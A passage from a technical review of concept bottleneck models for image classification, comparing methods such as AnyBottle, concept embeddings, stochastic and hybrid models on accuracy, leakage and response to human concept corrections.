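| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% |

The quality of the concepts matters a great deal when each class can use only five, but less when each class can use more. Averaged over six settings from 5 to 30 concepts per class, the random layer's accuracy on ImageNet was 39.6%, more than double its accuracy with five. Label-free CBM averaged 62.2%, within half a point of VLG-CBM's 62.7%.

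LM4CV's scores are low largely because NEC limits the number of concepts per class, and LM4CV connects every concept to every class. At an NEC of 5, it can therefore use only five concepts in total to distinguish 200 species, while the other methods can choose a different five for each species from a much longer list. NEC thus measures the length of each class's explanation rather than the width of the concept layer.

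Results with a different backbone conflict with the idea that a low NEC controls leakage. For CUB, Srivastava and colleagues also used ResNet-18, an image network already trained to identify the CUB species. At an NEC of 5, random units reached 68.9% accuracy, well above Label-free CBM's 53.5%. VLG-CBM reached 75.8% and the opaque network 76.7%.

The backbone's training probably explains much of this. Its 512 features already separate the species, and the random layer also had 512 units, so by the theorem the layer itself lost nothing. The only loss came from limiting each species to five units, and that still leaves almost 300 billion ways to choose the five. But on ImageNet, with a backbone that had also been trained on the classes, random units reached only 41.5% against 60.3% for Label-free CBM, so the backbone's training cannot be the whole explanation.

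VLG-CBM's gap of 0.9 points on CUB is less impressive than it looks, because random units with no meaning came within eight points of the opaque network on the same features, and VLG-CBM's concept labels already depend on the species. The gap also varies with the backbone. With CLIP features, VLG-CBM averaged 66.0% over the six settings, about ten points below its result with ResNet-18. De Santis and colleagues' linear model used features from a network that had not been trained on the species, and it trailed its opaque network by 13 points even with far more concepts per species.

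A low NEC does make explanations more honest. Many concept models show users only the five concepts that contributed most to a decision, even when hundreds of others also counted. Srivastava and colleagues tested this practice on CUB by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species and checking how many predictions changed:

| Model | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| VLG-CBM, trained for an NEC of 5 | 0.12% |
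| Label-free CBM | 49.21% |
| LaBo | 81.40% |
| LM4CV | 98.34% |

For one photograph, LaBo's five largest contributions were 0.02 each, while all the others added up to 41.25, so a user who saw only the top five would have learned almost nothing about the decision. On CUB, concepts absent from the picture made up 0.56% of VLG-CBM's top reasons, compared with 23.1% for Label-free CBM, whose explanations included reasons such as "NOT dark wingtips".

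Even at an NEC of 5, explaining a prediction completely can take more than five concepts. NEC is an average across classes, and some classes use more than five. The model also outputs the species with the highest total score, so explaining why it chose a cuckoo over a crow requires the concepts for both birds.

### Shorter lists with the same accuracy

Work from 2026 looks for concept layers that are narrow to begin with. AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues described earlier, uses a simple formula to choose each new concept. In each round, the method fits the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs by least squares and calls the part that they cannot reproduce the residual, *R*. It then scores every candidate *j* by

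*s*ⱼ = |*c*ⱼᵀ*R*| / |*c*ⱼ|

where *c*ⱼ lists the candidate's activations on all the training images. The score is high if the candidate is active on the images where the current list falls short. A near-copy of a concept already on the list gets a low score, however informative it is on its own, because the least-squares fit has already used that information. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added a pattern for toothed chains that helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres that helped with golf balls.

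Stammer and colleagues measured how much this selection contributes by removing its parts. Choosing concepts by the residual score alone, instead of at random, cut the average list from 231 concepts to 191 and the gap to the teacher from 2.1 points to 1.3. Searching only in the parts of an image that the teacher uses and the current model does not use reduced these to 166 concepts and 0.9 points. Filtering out weak candidates beforehand gave the rest of the improvement.

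Even the random choice came close to the teacher. That agrees with the theorem on random layers, although these units are patterns from a trained autoencoder rather than random numbers. The images that most strongly activated a concept also resembled each other more when the concepts were carefully selected, with a consistency score of 0.36 compared with 0.27 for random selection.

These small gaps contrast with the 13 points that De Santis and colleagues' linear model lost on CUB with 112 concepts. Most of the six datasets have only seven to 20 classes, so a short list of concepts can cover them more easily. But AnyBottle beat its teacher on Flowers-102, which has 102 classes. The main remaining difference is that the units of the CUB model must match attributes fixed in advance, but no experiment has compared the two approaches on the same birds and backbone.

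AnyBottle also lets the number of concepts vary from one image to the next, using nested dropout. Each training step picks a random length *l* between 1 and the full number of concepts *K*, and sets every concept after the *l*-th to zero. The first concept is always present, while the last appears in only one step out of *K*, so the label predictor learns to rely on the early concepts and to use the later ones to refine its predictions. The same trained model can then be used with any number of concepts from 1 to *K*.

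On three of the six datasets, the model reached 90% of its full accuracy with the first 27 concepts or fewer. For a single image, the model can add concepts in order and stop once it is confident enough. It needed two active concepts to recognise a gorilla with 90% confidence and three for a boxer dog. A harder picture of a polar bear took five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. Stopping early leaves fewer concepts to read, but an overconfident model would stop before reaching the concept that would correct its prediction.

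Chen and colleagues introduced Matryoshka concept bottleneck models in 2026 with the same aim, but for an existing list of concepts. According to Stammer and colleagues, the method orders the concepts and trains nested predictors for several fixed numbers of concepts, so a user chooses one number in advance for all images. Other work selects concepts from CLIP's phrases with a residual rule like AnyBottle's, and a recent extension arranges those phrases in a hierarchy.

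A short list of concepts can fail when the task is hard or the teacher is weak. On skin lesions, AnyBottle needed more than twice as many concepts to reach 98% of its full accuracy as it did to reach 90%. DN-CBM, a rival method, came closer to its own opaque reference on the same task, but used about ten times as many concepts.

On text, AnyBottle's results depended heavily on the teacher. When the teacher was a small trained network, AnyBottle sorted news articles by topic with 90.4% accuracy using 94 concepts, matching a linear classifier on 31,477 autoencoder features. When the teacher was a language model that named the topic without any training on the task, AnyBottle stopped at 30 concepts and reached 70.5% accuracy. A linear classifier on the 9,710 active features of the same autoencoder reached 88.3%, so the features contained information that AnyBottle did not select because the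 teacher had not used it.

Stammer and colleagues found that models with discrete concept activations usually needed more concepts than models with continuous ones to reach the same accuracy. Two concept lists of the same length are therefore comparable only if both use the same type of activation.

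## Experiments that represent each concept by a vector or a distribution

A model can describe each concept with more numbers instead of lengthening the concept list. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector. Probabilistic and stochastic models use distributions, which represent how uncertain the model is about a concept or how the concepts depend on each other. If accuracy rises while the list stays the same, either the model may have learned to predict and use its concepts better, or more information that the concepts don't describe may be passing from the photograph to the final prediction.

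### Two vectors for each concept

In the concept embedding model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, two small layers per concept turn the encoder's output into two vectors of *m* numbers each. The vector *c*⁺ stands for the concept being present and *c*⁻ for it being absent. A scoring function, with the same weights for every concept, takes both vectors and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

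*p* = σ(*w* · [*c*⁺, *c*⁻] + *b*)

The model then mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability:

*ĉ* = *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻

Concatenating the *k* mixed vectors gives a concept layer of *k*·*m* units, and a linear label predictor computes the species from this layer. The model is trained jointly, with the concept loss applied to each *p*.

This example uses invented numbers for "black bill" on the cuckoo photograph, with *m* = 2. If *c*⁺ = (2, 1), *c*⁻ = (0, 3), and the scoring function has weights (0.3, 0.2, 0.5, −1) and no constant, the logit is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0 − 3 = −2.2. This makes *p* 0.10, so the model wrongly predicts that the bill is not black. The mixed vector is 0.1 × (2, 1) + 0.9 × (0, 3) = (0.2, 2.8). If the label predictor's weights for "black-billed cuckoo" are 1 and −0.5 on these two units, the concept contributes 0.2 − 1.4 = −1.2 to that species' total.

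A birder who corrects the concept sets *p* to 1. The mixed vector becomes *c*⁺ = (2, 1), and the contribution rises to +1.5.

When a person marks a concept as present in a model with one score per concept, the label predictor receives the same value for every photograph. Here it receives the vector *c*⁺, which the encoder computes separately for each photograph. The label predictor can therefore receive different vectors for two birds with black bills, even after a person has confirmed that both bills are black.

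On CUB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 16 numbers per concept, so the concept layer grew from 112 units to 1,792. The label predictor needed 358,400 weights instead of 22,400.

### Corrections during training

Both vectors come from the same photograph, so the label predictor could learn not to use the difference between them. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly replace *p* with the concept's true value during training. At each step, they do this for each concept with a 25% probability, or for about 28 of the 112 concepts per photograph on CUB.

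These random interventions change how much the species label trains each vector. Let *g* be the task gradient at the mixed vector. Without a correction, *c*⁺ receives *p*·*g* and *c*⁻ receives (1 − *p*)·*g*, and both also receive gradient through *p*. In the cuckoo example, the "absent" vector would get 90% of the direct signal even though the bill is black. With a correction, *p* is the constant 1, so the "present" vector receives all of *g* and the "absent" vector receives nothing from the task. The concept loss still updates both vectors through the score.

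Raising the probability of a random intervention slightly lowered accuracy on CUB, but the model responded better to later corrections as the probability rose to about 25%. In models with a single score per concept, the same procedure helped slightly on CUB but hurt performance on a task with incomplete concepts. Those models have no spare capacity within each concept to adapt, so random corrections may only train the label predictor to rely less on each concept.

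Vectors also ease two of the training problems described earlier. With 1,792 units, the bird model can pass back all 199 directions of the species error. A confident score also no longer blocks the label's gradient. At *p* = 0.99, a sigmoid passes on about 1% of the gradient, whereas the "present" vector receives 99% of *g*. A concept embedding model therefore changes the layer's width, its gradients and the information it can hold, so a gain in accuracy could be due to any of these changes.

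### What the vectors add to accuracy

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the embedding model with scalar models on three small synthetic tasks and two sets of photographs. The network without concepts has a layer as wide as the embedding model's but no concept loss.

| Task | No concepts, equal width | Hard concepts | Soft concepts | Concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 99.2% |
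| Trigonometry | 98.5% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Dot | 97.6% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 97.1% |
| CUB | 73.4% | 67.1% | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| CelebA | 26.8% | 24.2% | 25.1% | 30.6% |

In the XOR task, the label is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts are complete, so the scalar models fail only because their label predictor is linear. The predictor adds a contribution from each concept, *a*(0) or *a*(1) from the first and *b*(0) or *b*(1) from the second. To classify all four cases correctly, *a*(0) + *b*(1) and *a*(1) + *b*(0) must both lie above the threshold, while *a*(0) + *b*(0) and *a*(1) + *b*(1) must both lie below it. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

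The embedding model also has a linear predictor, so the same argument applies to it if each vector depends only on its own concept. The model scored 99.2%, so at least one vector must contain information about the other concept or about the label itself. A small non-linear predictor would have solved the task with two plain scores.

The largest gain came on Dot, where the label is whether two random arrows in the plane are less than 90 degrees apart. Each concept records which side of a fixed line one of the arrows is on. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the gain as up to 45 points, but the accuracies in the table differ by 49. Two arrows on the same side of a line are less than 90 degrees apart three times in four, so the true concepts allow an accuracy of 75%. As before, reaching that accuracy requires an XOR-like rule. A better label predictor could therefore gain about 27 of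 the 49 points using the same concepts, and only the remaining 22 or so require information that the concepts lack.

The trigonometry task shows that a model can exceed such a limit without vectors. The label is whether the sum of two hidden numbers is positive, and the relevant concepts are their signs. If the signs differ, a guess based on the true concepts is right only half the time, so the limit is again 75%. Soft scores reached 98.4%, because a score can also indicate how large a number is.

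CelebA is the case with six concepts and 256 classes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the eight most evenly split facial attributes, made a class of every combination, and gave the models only six of the eight as concepts. If all classes were equally common, the ceiling for hard concepts would be the 25% calculated earlier, but some classes must be more common than others, which puts the real ceiling above 25%. With a ceiling of 25%, the hard model would have had to recognise all six attributes correctly on 97% of the faces to reach its 24.2% accuracy. If the attributes were that easy to recognise, the network without concepts would have done far better than 26.8%.

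Most of the errors on CelebA thus come from the difficulty of seeing the attributes. The pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and there were about 46 training examples per class. Vectors gained 5.6 points over soft scores, while a model of equal width trained without concept labels gained 1.7. The remaining 3.9 points probably come from the concept labels, which act as additional training data. Koh and colleagues' most accurate bird network benefited in the same way from predicting concepts as a side task.

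On CUB, the 95% confidence intervals were 70.4% to 76.3% for soft scores and 75.9% to 78.1% for vectors, so they overlap slightly. Almudévar and colleagues later found no advantage for vectors. Using twelve groups of CUB concepts, they measured 77.5% with vectors, 77.6% with soft scores and 77.4% without concepts.

An appendix to the original paper varies *m*, using a random quarter of CUB's concepts. Accuracy stopped improving at around 8 to 16 numbers per concept. With two numbers per concept, which gives a layer of 56 units, the embedding model's accuracy was less than 1.5 points below that of an equally wide network without concepts. At larger sizes it matched or beat that network. Tying units to concepts therefore reduces accuracy very little when each concept has two numbers, provided the second number can hold any information that helps the prediction.

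### Measuring information during training

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried to explain these results with the information plane, which plots the mutual information between the input and the concept layer against the mutual information between the concept layer and the label as training proceeds. They expected narrow layers to lose useful information as they compressed the input.

In the embedding model, information about the input rose throughout training. In the hard and soft scalar models, it fell after a while. The paper suggests that this compression, caused by the narrow layer, might explain those models' higher error. But information also fell in the network without concepts, whose layer was as wide as the embedding model's, so narrowness cannot explain the fall there. On CUB, that network was also about as accurate as the soft model.

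The estimate itself is also open to doubt. A trained network is deterministic, meaning that the same photograph always gives the same output. If the outputs are continuous and differ between photographs, the mutual information with a continuous input is infinite and cannot fall. To get a finite number, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues add imaginary Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the layer. Apart from terms that depend only on the layer's width and the noise, the estimate for *n* photographs is

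−(1/*n*) Σᵢ ln[(1/*n*) Σⱼ exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)]

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the layer's outputs for photographs *i* and *j*. The formula gives 0 if all the outputs coincide and ln *n* if they all lie far apart compared with the noise. It measures how spread out the outputs are, so doubling every output would raise the estimate without adding any information. The numbers in a concept vector can grow this way without limit, whereas sigmoid scores cannot exceed 1.

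Researchers had already debated the role of compression in ordinary networks. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that networks first absorb information about the input during training and then compress it, and they linked the compression to good generalisation. Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that compression depended on the activation function. It appeared with functions that flatten at both ends, where outputs cluster, and mostly vanished with rectified linear units, which do not flatten for large positive inputs. They also found networks that generalised well without compressing.

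Mutual information estimates are also hard to compare between layers of different widths. Parisini and colleagues warn that the estimates have biases that depend on the number of dimensions, so they do not compare estimates for vectors with estimates for single scores. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues scaled the noise variance with the width, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. The curves are therefore weak evidence that compression causes the accuracy gap.

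Even a correct estimate would not show whether more information about the input is desirable. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats the rising curve of embedding models as a defect and adds a training penalty on the information the concepts hold about the input.

### Whether a vector still means its concept

Parisini and colleagues object that nothing in training ties the mixed vector to its concept. The concept loss acts only on the score *p*, while the label predictor receives the vectors. As long as a pair of vectors gives the right score, the vectors can hold any amount of other information about the species. They argue that concept embedding models still face the trade-off and favour accuracy over interpretability.

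To test this, they trained embedding models with various settings and estimated how much of the label's entropy each concept's vector accounts for. Task accuracy rose with this share but did not follow concept accuracy. Raising the weight on the concept loss did not help, because it made each vector more informative about the other concepts as well as its own. No setting increased the information about a vector's own concept without also increasing the information about the others.

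The original results show similar signs. The embedding model identified 76.8% of the birds with only 28 concepts, almost as many as the 77.1% it identified with all 112. Photographs also formed smaller clusters by species within the vectors for "has white wings". A linear classifier predicted the 84 omitted concepts from the model's vectors with 94.3% accuracy.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues can reply that accuracy rose clearly as they corrected more concepts on CUB and CelebA. If the vectors carried only information about the species, setting a concept to its true value should have changed little. On CelebA, the embedding model ended with much higher accuracy than the scalar models, which gained little because their concepts were incomplete. The embedding model gained much less from corrections when it was trained without random interventions.

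Parisini and colleagues explain this success differently, by what they call alignment leakage. Under random interventions, the species label trains only the vector that matches the concept's true value, so that vector may become better at predicting the species. When a birder sets "black bill" to its true value, the model switches to the better-trained vector. The prediction may then improve because that vector indicates "cuckoo" more clearly, regardless of what it encodes about the bill.

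To test for this, they compared how much information the matching and non-matching vectors contain about the label. The matching vectors contained more on CUB and on a small synthetic dataset, and the difference grew as random interventions became more frequent. They found no such difference on two sets of synthetic images or on skin lesions. Alignment leakage therefore cannot explain every case in which corrections help, but it weakens the reply on CUB, and much of the evidence for that reply comes from CUB.

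When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set a few concepts to incorrect values, the embedding model lost little accuracy, while the accuracy of scalar models fell quickly. They suggest that the vectors for those values still contain information about the species. This robustness protects against users' mistakes, but it also means that the model can still predict "black-billed cuckoo" after a user marks the bill as not black.

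### Distributions over concepts

A leaf that covers half a bill makes the concept ambiguous, and a vector does not say so. In Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, the remedy is to represent each concept by a normal distribution over vectors:

*z*ⱼ ~ *N*(μⱼ(*x*), diag(σⱼ²(*x*)))

The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the vector, and a wide distribution means that the concept is uncertain. The model computes its uncertainty about the class from these distributions, so a user can trace an uncertain prediction to a cause such as a bird's obscured bill. The main benefit should be explanations that better reflect the model's uncertainty, rather than higher accuracy. However, Penaloza and colleagues found in example photographs that the model often assigned low uncertainty to concepts that were hard to see.

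*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives a simpler version that draws one logit per concept from a normal distribution and passes it through a sigmoid. Both versions treat the concepts as independent once the photograph is known, although real concepts are not. For example, if a birder confirms that a warbler is mainly yellow, its crown is probably yellow too.

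Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, model this dependence by drawing all the logits η from one joint distribution:

η ~ *N*(μ(*x*), Σ(*x*))

The covariance matrix Σ describes how the logits vary together. For CUB it has 6,328 distinct entries. The encoder either predicts them for each photograph or learns them once for the whole dataset. A training penalty discourages unnecessary links between concepts. The model samples hard concepts from the logits, so the layer still passes on *k* zeros and ones.

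When a person corrects concept 1, the standard formula for conditional normal distributions updates concept 2:

new μ₂ = μ₂ + (Σ₂₁ / Σ₁₁)(η₁′ − μ₁)

Suppose the logits for "mainly yellow" and "yellow crown" have means of −1 and −0.5, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Their scores are 0.27 and 0.38. A birder confirms that the bird is mainly yellow, so the model must replace that concept's logit. Koh and colleagues' rule would use the 95th percentile of the training logits, but if the predicted logit were already higher, the correction would lower it and push related concepts in the wrong direction. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead move the logit as far in the right direction as a 99% confidence region allows, here by 2.58. The logit for "yellow crown" then rises by 0.8 × 2.58 to 1.56, and its score rises from 0.38 to 0.83 without the birder correcting it.

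Before any corrections, the accuracies were:

| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, independent | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| Hard concepts, predicted one after another | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Stochastic, one covariance for all images | 68.2% | 70.7% |
| Stochastic, covariance for each image | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Concept vectors | 69.6% | 72.2% |

Modelling the dependence between concepts gained about two points on each dataset without adding units, roughly as much as using vectors did. The concept predictions also became better calibrated, so a score of 0.8 was right closer to 80% of the time. The average calibration error on CUB was 1.9% for the stochastic model, 2.4% for independent hard concepts and 3.3% for vectors. Predicting concepts one after another also captures dependence, but it took 15 times as long at test time.

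The stochastic models showed a larger gain when concepts were corrected. Their accuracy rose much faster than that of the other models, especially over the first few corrections, which are the ones a busy user might make. The embedding model did poorly in this test, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues had trained it without random interventions so that none of the models would be trained with corrections. The result therefore does not apply to the version that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues recommend, which is trained with random interventions.

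A stochastic model cannot supply information that its concept list lacks. In one test, Almudévar and colleagues had models name an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about shape. The stochastic model got 24.2% right, while models that used soft scores and vectors got 99.9% and 100%. Those high scores suggest that the soft scores and vectors leaked information about shape beyond what the concepts describe. However, drawing concepts from a distribution does not prevent leakage by itself. Parisini and colleagues note that, under joint or sequential training, sampled concepts will generally contain extra information about the label unless a hard threshold turns them into zeros and ones.

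Later work reuses these uncertainty estimates. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds the covariance to an already trained model. Its task score averaged 0.968 over a series of corrections, compared with 0.955 for the original model and 0.967 for a stochastic model trained from scratch. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide which concepts humans should annotate, and *ReCBM* (2026) uses it to decide which concepts may influence others and which need correcting.

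### Robots and Sudoku boards

For real photographs, nobody knows exactly which concepts determine the label, so Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, use synthetic benchmarks in which they write the labelling rule themselves. In the first, models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by features such as foot shape. An ordinary network got 88% right.

They tested four concept models, including the design from *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), which scores how well concepts and labels fit together. One concept list contained the seven concepts in the rule. The other contained twelve that annotators might have compiled from the training pictures, which showed only six of the ten kinds of foot. This second list therefore had no concept for the feet of 40% of the test robots. The table gives accuracy before any corrections and after correcting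 every concept.

| Model | Complete list, before | Complete list, after | Incomplete list, before | Incomplete list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per concept | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept vectors | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Energy-based | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the complete concept list, vectors were no more accurate than plain scores before corrections and less accurate afterwards. With the incomplete list, they were 8.2 points more accurate before corrections. This suggests that vectors help by carrying information missing from the list rather than by strengthening weak gradients, which would make training easier with either list. Still, no model beat the ordinary network on the incomplete list.

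Skirzyński and colleagues could trace each failure because they knew what was missing. The concept vectors contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, but in a form that a classifier fitted to familiar robots could not reliably use. When a concept is corrected, the probabilistic model replaces its vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept the model could not recognise, such as whether a robot has knees, these two learned vectors were almost identical, so a correction discarded information from the picture and added little. The energy-based model became 8 points more accurate when they removed the concepts from its loss, which suggests that learning an incomplete list of concepts had damaged its features.

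When the image–text model CLIP supplied the concept labels, correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of the model with plain scores from 71.9% to 53.6%. Rounding its own scores to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, because the model had been relying on the digits that rounding removes. The embedding model's accuracy stayed at 84.8%, but the procedure selected only about 5% of the robots for correction, so this result is not evidence that its concepts are robust.

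In the second benchmark, a model must decide whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. The 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, together determine the answer. A model may leave a board to a person, but it has to be right on 99% of the boards it labels itself. When the digits were clearly legible, the model with plain scores and the probabilistic model could each label 80% of the boards, the embedding model 73% and the energy-based model 53%. The ordinary network could label only 3%, probably because it had to learn the whole rule at once from a dataset of 1,000 boards. When the digits were hard to read, the model with plain scores could label the most boards, 59%, and none of the more elaborate models exceeded 40%.

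## Experiments that add unlabelled capacity

A concept vector stores extra information inside each concept. Other designs keep one score per concept and give the label predictor an extra input that has no concept labels. This can recover accuracy lost to an incomplete concept list. But the label predictor may then predict the label without using the concepts, in which case correcting the concepts no longer changes the prediction.

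### Hybrid and residual models

A hybrid model puts *k*′ unlabelled units, ψ(*x*), beside the *k* concept scores:

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*, ψ(*x*))

Joint training fits all parts of the model at the same time, but applies the concept loss only to the labelled concept scores *ĉ*. Ideally, the extra units learn the concepts that have no labels, and each score in *ĉ* encodes only its own concept. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* tested this with three independent concepts and a label that is "yes" when at least two of them are present. The model had labels for two of the concepts and one extra unit for the third.

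Over several runs, the free unit predicted the missing concept with an AUROC of 0.4 ± 0.4, where 0.5 is chance, and the paper concludes that the unit does not reliably learn it. This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because an AUROC near 0 means that the unit tracks the concept with its sign reversed, which is just as useful to a label predictor, and the wide spread suggests that many runs ended near 0 or 1. The named units failed more clearly, because they still held information about concepts other than their own. A model without the free unit had already reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the label through leakage, so moving that information elsewhere would have done little to improve label prediction.

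Opsahl and Antun use a skip connection, which carries encoder features around the concept layer and either adds them to the concept pathway or places them beside it. They wanted accuracy from few training images rather than interpretability. Their models generally beat both ordinary networks and plain concept models on CUB and on synthetic images of shapes.

The hybrid post-hoc model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) starts from a trained network with features *h*(*x*), builds a concept predictor on top, and then fits a residual *r* to make up for its errors. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe the result as a simple sum:

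*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*) + *r*(*h*(*x*))

If *f* is linear, correcting concept *j* changes the total for class *m* by *w*ₘⱼ(*c*ⱼ − *ĉ*ⱼ), whatever the residual is. The prediction changes only if this shift is larger than the lead the residual gives another class. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that the residual makes these models more accurate when concepts are missing, but also leakier.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant by Shang and colleagues that learns new directions *v* in the feature space, then tries to match each one to a human concept. The label predictor computes *f*(*ĉ*, *v*₁ᵀ*h*(*x*), *v*₂ᵀ*h*(*x*), …).

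### Hard concepts and the side channel

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives two reasons why hard concepts are less accurate than soft ones. The concept list may lack information, and the encoder predicts each concept separately. For example, if an animal has either fur or scales and the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5, sampling them separately produces both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time.

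Their autoregressive encoder avoids this by predicting the concepts in order, each one from the image and the concepts before it:

*p*(*c* | *x*) = ∏ⱼ *p*(*c*ⱼ | *x*, *c*₁, …, *c*ⱼ₋₁)

To handle a correction, the model draws many concept lists with the corrected values fixed. It weights each list by how probable those values are given the concepts before them, so a correction can also change concepts earlier in the order. The results on CUB were:

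| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent training | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint training, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard, concepts predicted separately | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted in order | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Predicting concepts in order gained 2.2 points on species and 13.4 points on complete concept lists. It also raised accuracy from 46.6% to 48.5% on a hospital task that scores how far a patient's vital signs are from normal. The hard bird models used a two-layer label predictor, while the soft ones used a linear predictor, and the hard models also trained for longer. Hardness alone therefore does not explain their lead over independent soft training.

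The two figures in the last row are almost equal, which suggests that the encoder identifies the species from the first few concepts and predicts the rest without using visual evidence from the wings or the tail. It can do this because CUB's labels are fixed for each species.

For missing information, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of binary latent concepts *z*, which the encoder also predicts from the image. Training maximises

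log *p*(*c* | *x*) + log E[*p*(*y* | *c*, *z*)]

where the average runs over values of *z* drawn from *p*(*z* | *x*). Because *z* consists of zeros and ones, no gradient passes through it, so they estimate the gradient from random samples. With 100 latent concepts, a hard model trained on only some of CUB's concept groups matched a soft joint model trained on the same groups.

A user can also switch the side channel off. A small extra network guesses *z* from the concepts alone, and Havasi and colleagues found that accuracy then fell back to that of a hard model without a side channel. Comparing the two modes also gives an estimate of how complete the concepts are:

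completeness = *I*(*Y*; *C*) / *I*(*Y*; *C*, *X*)

In the earlier example of eight yes-or-no traits, six of them named, completeness is 6/8 = 0.75 even though the named traits allow an accuracy of only 25%. On CUB, completeness reached 1 while extra concepts were still helping a predictor that receives their true values. Havasi and colleagues explain that some labels describe parts the photograph does not show, so they help identify the species but add no information from the image.

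### What the extra units make up for

Marcou and colleagues measured the gain from adding unlabelled units to models with short and long concept lists. Their model extends the stochastic design of Vandenhirtz and colleagues by using one joint normal distribution for the concept logits and 20 unlabelled logits. All the models have linear label predictors.

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | CUB, 112 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts |
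|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 64.8% | 68.6% | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Linear predictor on true concepts | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% | 100% |
| Hard concepts | 47.9% | 69.6% | 68.2% | 92.3% |
| Stochastic | 49.0% | 71.3% | 68.4% | 91.9% |
| Stochastic with 20 extra units | 68.2% | 71.8% | 91.8% | 92.8% |

The extra units raised accuracy by 19 to 23 points with the short concept lists and by at most one point with the long ones. On the animals, most of the gain came from supplying information that the short lists lacked. A predictor given the true values of nine concepts is 76.2% accurate, so the missing information accounts for a loss of 24 points. Mistakes in predicting the concepts lower the hard model's accuracy by another eight points.

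The proportions are reversed on the birds. The true values of the 22 concepts identify 84.9% of the birds, so species with identical concept values account for about 15 of the 52 points that the hard model loses. Wrongly predicted concepts account for the other 37. With 112 concepts, a linear predictor can still identify the species despite a few mistakes, but with 22, one mistake may be enough to make it predict the wrong species. The extra units therefore also compensate for unreliable concept scores, so a gain from adding them does not by itself show that concepts are missing.

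Debot and Marra note that a model with complete concepts may also use extra units in the side channel to make up for a weak label predictor. For example, a linear predictor cannot solve the XOR task described earlier from two plain scores. If one extra unit supplies "the first but not the second" and another supplies the reverse, the predictor only has to add them.

### Why corrections can stop working

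In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that hybrid models were accurate but barely responded to interventions. This happens because of joint training. The concept scores and the extra units come from the same photograph, and the task loss depends only on the predicted species, whichever inputs produced it. Once the extra units identify the species, the error is small, and so is the gradient that would strengthen the concept weights. The concept loss does not strengthen these weights because it trains only the concept scores.

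Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra units put the yellow-billed cuckoo 6 points ahead of the black-billed cuckoo, and that the weight on "black bill" favours the black-billed cuckoo by 0.5. Correcting the "black bill" score from 0.10 to 1 reduces that lead by 0.45, so the model still gives the wrong answer.

The number of extra units can affect how much correcting concepts improves accuracy. Marcou and colleagues trained their model on the 22 bird concepts with 20 and with 500 extra units, using only the ordinary losses. Accuracy rose as they corrected concepts in the model with 20 extra units, but hardly changed in the one with 500. The concept scores were about equally good in both, so the difference lay in how the label predictor used them.

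The benefit of corrections also depends on how complete the concept set is. Espinosa Zarlenga found that corrections did not help large hybrids, residual post-hoc models or jointly trained soft models with only 22 of the 112 concepts, but helped every leaky model he tested with the full set, though some only slightly.

### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate and few people will use it. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information missing from the list without replacing the concepts.

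His definition divides each concept's representation into a part *C̄*ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual *R*ᵢ, which it leaves alone. In a hybrid model, *C̄*ᵢ is the concept score and the extra units are a residual that all concepts share. Leakage is benign under two conditions:

- Sufficiency: *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*)
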